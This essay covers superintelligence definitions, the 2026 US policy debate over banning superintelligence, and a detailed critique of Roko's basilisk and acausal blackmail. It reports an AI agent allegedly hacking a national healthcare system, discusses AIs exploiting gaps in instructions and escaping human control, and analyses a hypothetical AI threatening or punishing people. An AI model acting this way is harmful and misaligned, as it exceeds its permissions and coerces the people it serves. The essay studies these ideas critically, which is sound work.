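# Superintelligence scenarios and the AI policy debate

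## Superintelligence, thought experiments and scenarios

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics to persuasion. People have argued about the idea for some sixty years, often through stories about a machine that redesigns itself, a machine that follows an order too literally, or AI that slips out of human control year by year. In the 2020s these stories moved from philosophy papers and web forums into company statements, bills and speeches in the US Senate. Whether they belong there depends partly on the kind of story and partly on what the people telling it mean by "superintelligence".

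### What counts as superintelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good developed the idea of superintelligence in the 1960s under the name "ultraintelligent machine". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, a teaching case in ethics by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes his definition, which requires the machine to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

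Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI capability because AI improves AI. He thought it would "unquestionably" happen, but the passage does not establish how large each improvement would be. If each improvement is harder to reach than the last, the same loop could produce slow growth or a plateau.

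Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later work on AI safety concerns that condition, but it is easily left out when the passage is quoted. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends just before it.

Most writers now start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. The intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue, and Bostrom left open whether it has conscious experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although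 they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and perform far worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide readership, kept the breadth of this definition but compared the intellect with humans in general rather than the best of them.

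Both of Bostrom's versions require superintelligence to exceed human ability broadly and by a large margin. Computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, but the breadth requirement excludes systems such as chess programs and pocket calculators. The margin requirement separates superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

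Popular accounts often arrange these ideas in levels. BusinessToday's *'AI is like fake news'*, for instance, puts today's single-task systems at the bottom, AGI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. The bottom level no longer describes frontier models, the most capable systems of the leading companies. These models now solve complex, multi-step problems on their own and write code, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). They are broad, and better than experts at some tasks. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), considers them still nowhere near the superintelligence that researchers describe. How close they are depends on the definition, and journalists do not always use Bostrom's. AP applies the word to any model that exceeds human-level intelligence, which is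 a lower threshold than his.

Good hoped for the machine, but many later writers fear that it poses an existential risk. This is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again decide anything that matters. Present harms are the damage that AI already does: biased decisions, fraud, intimate deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and lost jobs. Investigators can count present harms and interview the victims, but to assess the risk of extinction they have only arguments, analogies and early signs.

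Some speakers fall on both sides of this division. Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI threatens jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy, and that he worries even more about the future of the human race, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

### Five kinds of statement

People who argue about superintelligence make at least five kinds of statement, often in the same speech. Evidence that refutes one kind may not affect another.

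A thought experiment tests a principle with an imagined case, without claiming that the case will happen. In 2010, a user of the web forum LessWrong posted a notorious AI example, Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. No laboratory result can refute a case like this, because it is not a prediction. To refute it, a critic has to show that the imagined agent would not act that way under the story's own assumptions, or that the assumptions contradict one another.

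An illustrative parable uses an extreme example to make a general claim vivid, and it is the general claim that needs testing. The best-known is the paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Connolly and colleagues retell two less familiar parables from Muehlhauser and Helm, who wrote in 2012 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing harm. In the first, a very powerful machine is told to maximise pleasure and may wire everyone up to devices that deliver endless pleasant sensations. In the second, the machine may painlessly kill everyone because it was told to minimise suffering and the dead do not suffer.

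The story illustrates the claim that a harmless-sounding goal can lead to disaster when a capable system pursues it without limit. The objection that nobody would give a machine the order in the story does not refute this claim. Evidence that AI systems are getting steadily better at acting on what people meant, even when the literal instruction differs, would count against it, while evidence that they find and exploit gaps in their instructions would support it.

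A dated scenario describes a series of events, their causes and when they happen. The obvious example is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and superintelligence follows. The dates and every step are part of the evidence, and the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a scenario needs five independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance, all five happen only about a third of the time. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written.

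Bostrom's 1998 paper is an early example of a dated claim that a reader can take apart. He made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, a window that still has about seven years to run. Part of the case was arithmetic about hardware:

- A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal holds perhaps 5 bits. That comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second.
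- The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reasoned from the computing needed to imitate the retina, arrived at a much lower figure of 10¹⁴.
- The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². Moravec's figure was therefore about six doublings away. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected a machine of that power between 2004 and 2008. For the higher figure he gave about 2015 or 2024.

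Anyone can check those dates against the record of supercomputers, but doing so does not settle the claim about software, that researchers would learn enough about brains and learning to use the hardware. Even if the computers arrive on time, researchers may never build a mind that runs on them.

Probability estimates are harder to test. People in the field use "p(doom)" for a stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AP reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Sanders told the Senate that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. The two estimates measure different things, because Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction.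 His estimate, as AP reports it, also has no deadline, so there is no date by which it could be proved wrong.

Even a clear estimate with a deadline is hard to refute with a single outcome. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25 percent, an optimist puts it at 1 percent, and the catastrophe does not happen. The pessimist gave that result a 75 percent chance and the optimist gave it 99 percent, so the odds in the pessimist's favour fall by only about a quarter (0.75 divided by 0.99 is 0.76). Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the century, but a forecaster who says only "more probable than not" expects to miss fairly often. A long run of misses by the same person or method would count against estimates like these, as would a flaw in the reasons behind the number.

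Reports of observed incidents are stronger evidence, provided that somebody has checked them. In the same speech Sanders said that the Australian prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, hacked into the country's healthcare system. Server logs, the company's own records or an outside investigation could disprove that account, for example by showing that a person directed the intrusion or that the agent had permission. A confirmed incident shows what one system did under particular conditions. Predicting what a far more capable system would do requires a further argument, which may well be good.

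The Senate speech combined an incident, a probability estimate and a list of present harms to support a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. This isn't dishonest, but a listener can reasonably believe the Australian story while doubting Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

### The people who tell the stories and the people who object

Many of these stories come from a small, closely connected group. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong in February 2009 as an offshoot of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about human rationality written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong's best-known texts are the "Sequences", long series of essays in which Yudkowsky taught readers to notice their own biases and to revise beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Readers of LessWrong and related blogs became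 known as the rationalist community. Yudkowsky also helped to create the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, so the forum developed alongside a research programme on dangerous AI.

Effective altruism is a related movement whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Some concentrate on global health or animal welfare, others on existential risk. The movement partly overlaps with the LessWrong community. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents identified as effective altruists. Another survey found that 31 percent of effective altruists in 2014 had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but by 2020 the share had fallen to 8.2 percent.

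AI companies build the technology and also warn about it. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Some in the industry use the word "superintelligence" in their names. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies are saying that if they succeed, there is a good chance of ending human life, which he compared to Russian roulette.

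Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, are among the most prominent critics who put present harms first. They object partly on grounds of evidence, because biased systems and exploited workers exist and superintelligence does not, and partly because they think extinction stories draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. A critic can hold either view without the other, since someone may think superintelligence is possible and still want regulators to begin with fraud.

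### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Within a few months the word has entered ordinary politics. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). In a company post that day, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to ban it in September (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). That same month, President Donald Trump ordered official documents to call AI "Super Intelligence", giving nearly the same word a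 different meaning (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

### Three questions to ask of any scenario

Is it true? For a dated scenario this means asking how probable each step is, and for a thought experiment whether the reasoning holds.

A scenario can be useful for policy without being likely, just as a hospital may rehearse for a flood it does not expect. Sanders made this kind of argument when he accepted that AI might turn out safely without action by Congress but said that he would "be rather safe than sorry". Replying only that superintelligence is improbable does not answer him, because his case rests on the size of the possible loss. His case also depends on what the precaution would sacrifice, and a permanent ban might lose some of the benefits to science and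 healthcare that Sanders himself credits to AI.

The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* reports that Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, dismissed the government's new name for AI as "just marketing" that suits the developers. He may be right about whom the name helps, but superintelligence could still be possible and dangerous. To find out how a word or story has affected debate, one has to look at hearings, budgets, statutes and news coverage, and compare them with what would probably have happened without it.

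## Roko's basilisk, its argument and the objections to it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future AI that is meant to be benevolent punishes people. It owes much of its fame to an attempt to suppress it. Later retellings misrepresented an argument against one design for AI as an appeal for money, and exaggerated the worry of some readers into a general panic. The reasoning fails, but the obvious objection, that nobody can influence the past, does not fully explain why.

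### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko Mijic, who posted under his first name, was a prolific contributor to LessWrong and an intern at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. On 22 July 2010 he wrote that if the institute's work on dangerous AI mattered more than anything else, a good person would give it everything, but that some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the donations. The next day he proposed a solution in a second post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick".

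That post also contained the threat, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a detailed account by editors hostile to LessWrong, reproduces the central passage. Roko supposed that people succeed in building a powerful AI with good aims. Such an AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than their whole disposable income. Fear of this punishment would make donors give more, and so make the good outcome more likely. The AI would punish perhaps the less generous half of the people who had tried to help, and leave alone everyone who had ignored the subject. Roko added that the AI would be even more likely to want to punish a donor who gave more out of fear.

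Roko had in mind the AI that Yudkowsky himself had proposed. Under "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), it would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. Roko feared that it would reason like a utilitarian, choosing whatever produces the greatest total welfare, and would accept cruelty to a few donors to save many lives. About 150,000 people die every day, so an AI able to prevent those deaths would save about 55 million lives by arriving a year earlier.

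Roko's remedy relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket therefore wins in some branch. Roko argued that if the donor has firmly resolved to give all the winnings to AI research, he has kept his side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether Roko was doing this himself, he answered "sure". The remedy looks weak even on its own terms, because lotteries pay out less than they take in. Across all the branches, AI research would receive less than if each donor had given it the ticket money directly.

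Rob Bensinger, defending the forum in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), argued that Roko's post was the opposite of the appeal for donations that many retellings describe. One commenter had objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side and wanted a design that could not use such threats against people trying to reduce the risk. The claim "if we build this AI, it will torture us" can equally support helping the AI or never building it, and Roko drew the second conclusion. Bensinger also noted that the retellings cite nobody who used the argument to raise money. Still, Roko's post did advise existing donors on how to satisfy the AI, and he stated his objection to the design most plainly in the comments, so a reader of the post alone could easily have missed it.

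### The deletion, the ban and the reported panic

Yudkowsky answered with a furious comment that called Roko an idiot. Within four hours, according to RationalWiki, he had deleted the post and the whole discussion. He wrote in his comment that only a person's thinking about such blackmail in sufficient detail could give a superintelligence a motive to carry it out, and he was not sure that he knew enough detail himself. He also thought it was obviously right to accept exchanges that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail.

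He wrote in his deletion notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and he banned all further discussion of it. Roko himself was not banned, but he left of his own accord and deleted his other posts. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. The ban on discussion ended in October 2015, a little over five years after the post.

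In 2014 Yudkowsky explained his reaction on Reddit. He wrote that he had "very foolishly" shouted at Roko because he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured would promptly publish it. He said he had never thought Roko's version was correct, but he feared that some unknown variant might work. Since readers had nothing to gain from the idea, he saw no reason to leave the post up, however improbable the idea was. He also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

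The 2010 record suggests that Yudkowsky had more doubt than this account implies. The deletion notice called the claims only "hopefully" false, and the angry comment referred to giving superintelligences an increased motive to do evil. Both are consistent with his rejecting Roko's argument while taking seriously the chance that a better one existed. Neither supports the common story that he or his forum believed in the basilisk. Commenters rejected the argument at the time, although RationalWiki reports that some of them also complained that reading it had put them at greater risk.

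The evidence of distress among readers is real but thin:

- Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares over the idea. That person had met it before the post existed, since something like the basilisk was already under discussion there.
- Yudkowsky's notice mentioned "some readers" without a number or a name.
- RationalWiki's editors say that distressed LessWrong readers began to email them for help, because their site was almost the only place that discussed the subject.
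- A 2016 survey of LessWrong users and former users asked whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8 percent) said yes, 189 (11.8 percent) said yes but only because they worry about everything, and 1,275 (79.4 percent) said no.

RationalWiki takes the survey as a sign of "ongoing concern", though it acknowledges that the respondents selected themselves. The survey can't show that the concern was ongoing, because it asked about any anxiety at any time, and a person who felt uneasy for one evening in 2010 would have answered yes. Some people did suffer, possibly severely if they were prone to obsessive worry, but there is no recorded evidence that the community panicked.

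### The name

People on LessWrong first called Roko's text "the Forbidden Post". A commenter had compared it to the lethal image in David Langford's short story "BLIT" (*Interzone*, 1988), and another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a glance. In Langford's story, it is a picture called the Parrot, whose pattern makes the human brain crash like a computer.

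A terrorist called Robbo sprays the Parrot on walls, wearing goggles that break up his view of it. The police arrest him, and four officers die when they look at his stencil. In his cell, Robbo cannot stop his mind from assembling the fragments he glimpsed through the goggles, and the completed image kills him too.

Robbo's death resembles the worry about the basilisk, since a person who has heard an idea cannot choose to forget it. The name is misleading in other ways, because Langford's picture kills anyone who sees it, whatever they believe, while Roko's argument threatens only people who understand it, accept several unusual premises and let it influence them.

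### Newcomb's problem, timeless decision theory and precommitment

The obvious reply to Roko is that an AI cannot change what people did before it existed, so punishing them is pointless. A puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 helps explain why some people on LessWrong did not find this conclusive.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is nearly always right fills two boxes before you choose between taking both and taking only the opaque one. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Taking both adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, but people who take both nearly always get only $1,000, while people who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1 million. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 for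 taking one box and $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000 for taking both. At 99 percent accuracy, that is $990,000 against $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever p exceeds 50.05 percent.

Under causal decision theory, a person should choose the act that causes the best result. This means taking both boxes, because the choice cannot alter what is already in them. Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act that would be the best news about the result, which means taking only one box.

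The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) compares this with a case that Yudkowsky used. In it, gum protects against throat abscesses, but people who chew gum die of them more often than others because people at high risk happen to like gum. Chewing is therefore evidence of a high risk, even though it lowers that risk. Simple evidential reasoning favors abstaining, while causal reasoning favors chewing. Yudkowsky thought the right answers were to take one box and to chew the gum, but neither theory gives both answers.

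Under his alternative, timeless decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including inside a predictor's model of it. The predictor filled the boxes by working out how you would reason, so you should take one box. You should still chew the gum, because your reasoning didn't affect whether you have a weak throat.

Another example is a game against an exact copy of yourself. Each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. An agent following causal decision theory defects, because that pays more whatever the copy does. But the copy will do the same as you, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each, and a timeless agent cooperates.

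Yudkowsky did not finish timeless decision theory. His paper of about 120 pages puts off the formal statement of the decision procedure. Anyone who claims that a future AI would follow the theory is therefore predicting the behaviour of an agent that nobody has fully specified.

Precommitment means binding yourself in advance to an act you would not choose when the time came. You should bind yourself to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, if you can. A timeless agent behaves as if it had already made every such useful commitment, even if it first hears of the problem when the boxes are on the table. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* observes that this makes "precommitment" a misnomer, since the agent doesn't have to do anything beforehand.

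During the ban, a LessWrong user tried to stop the deletions with a precommitted threat, but Yudkowsky did not give way. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the user recalled precommitting to increase existential risk by 0.0001 percent for every post or comment censored. According to RationalWiki, he planned to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of encouraging harmful regulation. If the figure means an added one-in-a-million chance of extinction, each deletion would have caused about 7,000 deaths on average in a world of seven billion people.

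That user had to announce his threat, but an acausal threat is meant to work without any announcement, because the target predicts what the threatener will do. For example, an engineer might have the complete program of a machine that somebody will certainly switch on in a hundred years. She reads that the machine will destroy things she cares about unless she leaves it a large sum, so she leaves the money. She would have kept it if the program did not contain that condition. The machine's policy makes a difference to what she does before the machine exists, without any signal travelling backwards in time. Roko applied this reasoning to donors and a future AI.

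### The argument in five premises

The popular version of the basilisk runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence that aims at the greatest total welfare will exist.
2. It will want to have existed sooner, because every day of delay costs lives.
3. It will be able to punish people who are still alive, or copies of people who have died.
4. People who foresee the punishment will help to build it.
5. So it has reason to punish those who foresaw it and did not help.

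Roko's own second premise was slightly different. The AI's goal was to have donors make a good outcome more likely, and creating the AI earlier was only part of that. The difference matters because haste can produce a badly designed AI, so a benevolent AI would prefer its builders to be careful rather than frightened and rushed.

### Would a benevolent AI do this?

Many readers object that an AI that tortures people is not benevolent, so its builders would have failed. Yudkowsky agreed, and put the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it at about zero. He said that if he expected a design to do this, he would build a different one.

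The objection is strong against torture but weaker against punishment in general. Decent societies fine and imprison people to deter others, so benevolence does not rule out every threat. Roko could also point to Yudkowsky's writing, which defended torturing one person for 50 years to spare a vast enough number of people a speck of dust in the eye. But Yudkowsky did not propose building that calculation into an AI. CEV was supposed to find out what people would want on reflection, and few people want to torture donors. Roko's point has some merit as a warning against crude utilitarian machines, but the warning hardly needs the blackmail scenario, since a machine that would do anything to increase total welfare could commit many simpler atrocities.

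The novelist Charles Stross raised a different objection, about responsibility. If the superintelligence emerges through many rounds of AI improving AI, people today influence it only remotely. Stross compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do. This objection matters less to a utilitarian, who asks only whether the threat works, than to someone who asks whether the punishment is deserved. But it also helps show that the threat would work badly, since the AI gains little by frightening a donor whose money has a tiny and uncertain effect on when the AI arrives.

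### Is the copy you?

If the AI arrives within your lifetime, it can punish you directly. If you are dead, it has to create a copy of you, usually a computer simulation, which raises both a practical and a philosophical question.

To simulate a person who has died, the AI would need detailed information about their brain. Letters, photographs and forum posts record very little of it, and most of the rest is lost when the brain decays. A simulation built from these records would be a different person with the same name and some of the same opinions.

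Suppose instead that the AI can make perfect copies of the dead. Then it can also revive people who died before it arrived, so deaths caused by delay need not be permanent. This weakens the premise that every day counts, which supplied the motive for punishment. A commenter on *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* worked through this dilemma, and RationalWiki makes the same point. Some motive remains, because a revived person has still suffered and missed years of life. But the argument requires an AI that can rebuild you for torture and yet cannot, or will not, revive the people it regrets losing.

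The philosophical question is whether you should fear for a perfect copy of yourself as you fear for yourself. Yudkowsky thinks a mind is a pattern of information, so the copy is you as much as the original is. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a blogger doubts that he is even the same person as his future self, and finds selfish concern for a distant copy baffling. On that view, the threat loses its special force because the AI is threatening somebody else.

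Doubts about whether a copy of a person would be the same person reduce the pressure on the target but do not refute the argument. People give in to kidnappers who hold somebody else, and a person who cares about strangers has some reason to prevent the torture of a stranger who shares his memories. One commenter remarked that an AI would do better to threaten his family.

A further variant tries to answer these doubts by supposing that the AI runs many perfect simulations of your life, in which case you may be in one now, with the punishment still to come. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who wrote on LessWrong, had described a related threat by a confined AI in February 2010, but Roko did not rely on it. But the AI could not be sure that it was not in a simulation itself, run by something more powerful to find out whether it would torture people.

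### Would punishing pay?

In an example with invented numbers, a thousand people hear of the basilisk and 20 are frightened enough to help. Each helper is worth 100 units to the AI, and punishing one person uses up 1 unit. When the AI comes into existence, it has already received 20 × 100 = 2,000 units of help. Punishing the other 980 people would use 980 units and leave it with 1,020, whereas punishing nobody would leave it with all 2,000.

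The 20 helpers were responding to an AI they had imagined after reading a forum post. They could not observe the real AI's policy, and they would have helped in the same way if it had been merciful. So even if the fourth premise is true of some people, the fifth does not follow.

Punishing can benefit the AI only if the number of helpers depends on what the AI will really do. Let h be the number who help if it will punish, and k the number who help if it will not. Punishing leaves the AI with 100h − (1,000 − h), and not punishing leaves it with 100k. Punishing is better only if 101h is greater than 100k + 1,000. The table shows four cases.

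| What the 1,000 people know and do | Helpers if the AI punishes | Helpers if it does not | Units if it punishes | Units if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot see its policy and act on what they imagine | 20 | 20 | 1,020 | 2,000 |
| They can see its policy, and only a real threat moves them | 20 | 0 | 1,020 | 0 |
| They can see its policy, and a real threat adds ten helpers | 30 | 20 | 2,030 | 2,000 |
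| They can see its policy, and a real threat drives helpers away | 5 | 20 | −495 | 2,000 |

In the second and third cases the AI gains by being the kind of agent that punishes, so "you cannot change the past" does not settle the matter. Causal decision theory gives that answer, but an agent using timeless decision theory would care whether people had correctly predicted its policy, much as someone facing Newcomb's problem cares what the predictor foresaw. With these numbers, ten extra helpers would be enough to make punishment worthwhile.

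Roko's argument fails because nobody knows enough about how a future AI would reason to predict its real policy. RationalWiki compares a human modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they were trying. People can only imagine such an AI, and they would imagine the same thing whether the real one turned out vengeful or kind.

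The AI could also bluff. Its ideal outcome is that people believe in the punishment and do the work, and it never has to use any resources on punishing them. A target who understands this has to expect a bluff. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, a commenter objected that the AI would have to fool people who lived before it existed, which even a superintelligence cannot do. That is true, and it counts against the basilisk, because the AI cannot prove to those people whether it will punish them.

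### Refusing blackmail, and rival AIs

Even if the knowledge were available, you could still refuse. If you adopt a policy of never yielding to blackmail, and the AI predicts you accurately, it will predict that threatening you would achieve nothing and that punishing you would waste resources. If it can't predict you accurately enough to see this, it can't build a good copy of you to torture either. Donors might also react like Roko's pitchfork mob and try to prevent the AI instead of helping it, which is the fourth case in the table.

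Refusing to give in to threats is good practical advice, but nobody has proved that timeless decision theory or its relatives always resist blackmail. If you can commit to ignoring threats, a threatener may be able to commit to ignoring your commitment. One critic in the discussion under Bensinger's post argued that the first party to commit usually wins, and that agents who reason acausally may lose even the advantage of going first. People can still refuse without a proof, since no decision theory binds them and they turn down threats every day without using one.

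An AI that punishes people who failed to help is also only one of the vast number that somebody could imagine. Another might punish everyone who did help, because it hates having been created or wants to discourage people from giving in to threats. If the first kind has probability p, the second has probability q, and both inflict the same harm, helping lowers your expected punishment in proportion to p − q. The threat therefore gives you a reason to help only if you have grounds for thinking p is larger. This is the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for living as a believer because hell is infinitely bad. In 2020 Roko accepted that the reply applies to his basilisk.

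The reply is weaker than it looks if it simply assumes that p and q are equal. Someone who fears the basilisk can answer that an AI is more likely to reward its makers than to punish them, because most agents are glad to exist. But p − q is the difference between two numbers that nobody can estimate. Anyone who acts on it because the harm is so large is falling for Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome dominates the calculation. The rivals weaken the threat considerably, but the stronger objection is that people's fears aren't linked to the AI's real policy, which removes the AI's reason to punish without requiring any estimate of probabilities.

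### Open questions about acausal threats

Roko's argument fails for people because they cannot read a future machine's mind. Two programs that can inspect each other's code might come much closer to doing so. They could then make credible promises, which would let them cooperate where ordinary reasoning leads both to defect, but they could also make credible threats. Decision theorists would like a rule that preserves credible promises and makes threats useless, but no one has yet produced one with a full proof.

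Under updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed after Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses a whole policy in advance instead of judging each act when it comes up. An agent that chooses the policy that serves it best across all the situations it might face has a reason not to be easy to blackmail, even when giving in to a particular threat would do it less harm.

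Yudkowsky has suggested how such a policy might treat an unfair demand. Two people can share $10 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. You think $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6. You could accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other person receives slightly less than $5 on average and gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share. You also lose money when the deal fails, but you remove the incentive for unfair demands without always refusing them.

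Such rules require a way to tell blackmail from an ordinary incentive, and people disagree about where the line falls. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the LessWrong user who tied deletions to existential risk denied that he was blackmailing anyone. He argued that blackmail is a one-off, while he was making a lasting change to incentives, as a law does. Most people will find this comparison unconvincing, since nobody gave him the authority to make laws. Yet a parking fine is also a precommitment to impose a penalty, and a rational agent that ignored every penalty as blackmail would be impossible to govern. One possible test is whether the other side would still want to do the harmful thing if it could not influence you by doing it. This test is not enough by itself, because it would also count a parking fine as a threat.

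### How to handle a suspected information hazard

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading information that is true or that people believe. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous because they are correct, but the basilisk could do harm even if its argument is wrong, because a person frightened by it loses sleep either way.

Yudkowsky defended deleting Roko's post on the grounds that readers had nothing to gain from it. If the argument was bad, they would learn nothing, and if some version of it was good, learning it would put them in danger. His critics answered that LessWrong was then the main public forum for discussing how AI designs might go wrong, and that Roko claimed to have found a fault in one. Someone who thinks an AI design could lead to torture has a good reason to warn people before they build it. But a public post is a poor way to warn them if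 the warning itself puts readers at risk, and Roko had said that it might.

The deletion failed because it made the topic look forbidden and therefore interesting, an example of the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it. Outsiders then reconstructed the argument from fragments. The deleted threads had contained many rebuttals, so the ban also made it harder for worried readers to find reasons not to worry. Bensinger, who was defending the forum, thought the strategy was bad whether or not anyone could repair the argument. If someone might be able to, Yudkowsky should not have scolded Roko about it in public, and if nobody could, the continued ban taught people nothing about handling real hazards.

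Deletion sometimes works, but people generally hear only about the cases where it fails. A commenter under Bensinger's post pointed to Reddit, where moderators can remove a comment without telling its writer, and said that an automatic filter on one large technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anybody noticed. In Roko's case, much of the damage probably came from the attention Yudkowsky drew to the deletion by combining it with capital letters, an insult and a prohibition.

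A moderator who suspects that a post is hazardous can begin by messaging the author privately and, if few people have read the post, quietly removing it. Bostrom, in his typology of information hazards, thought that in many cases the best course was to carry on as if no hazard existed. Once an idea has spread, openly explaining why it fails is likely to help frightened readers more than silence. LessWrong finally published such an explanation in October 2015.

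## Why policy practitioners dismiss the basilisk

By the time LessWrong lifted its ban in October 2015, outsiders had already turned the basilisk into a joke about people who worry about AI. An official who hears of it today will probably hear the joke first. Governments prepare for many dangers that sound far-fetched, so ridicule alone would not keep them from considering the basilisk. The bigger obstacle is that nobody can say what a government should do about it.

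### From forum post to public joke

In July 2014 the online magazine Slate ran an article headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". It reported Yudkowsky as saying that Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeats this sentence, which goes further than the 2010 record does.

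Popular retellings also changed the argument. The Conversation presented it as a question about what to do if we are certain that an all-powerful, self-aware AI is coming and it might punish us for eternity. This version leaves out Roko's donors and his AI's good intentions. IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* warns readers that they might regret reading about the idea, and calls a ban that lasted more than five years brief.

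The basilisk reached the gossip pages in 2018 through Elon Musk. He had thought of the pun "Rococo basilisk", after the ornate eighteenth-century style, and looked it up online. The musician Grimes had already used it in her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood", which featured a Marie Antoinette character called "Rococo Basilisk". Musk wrote to her on Twitter, and they soon appeared as a couple at the Met Gala in New York. The same year, Gilfoyle, a programmer in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, brought up the idea on the show.

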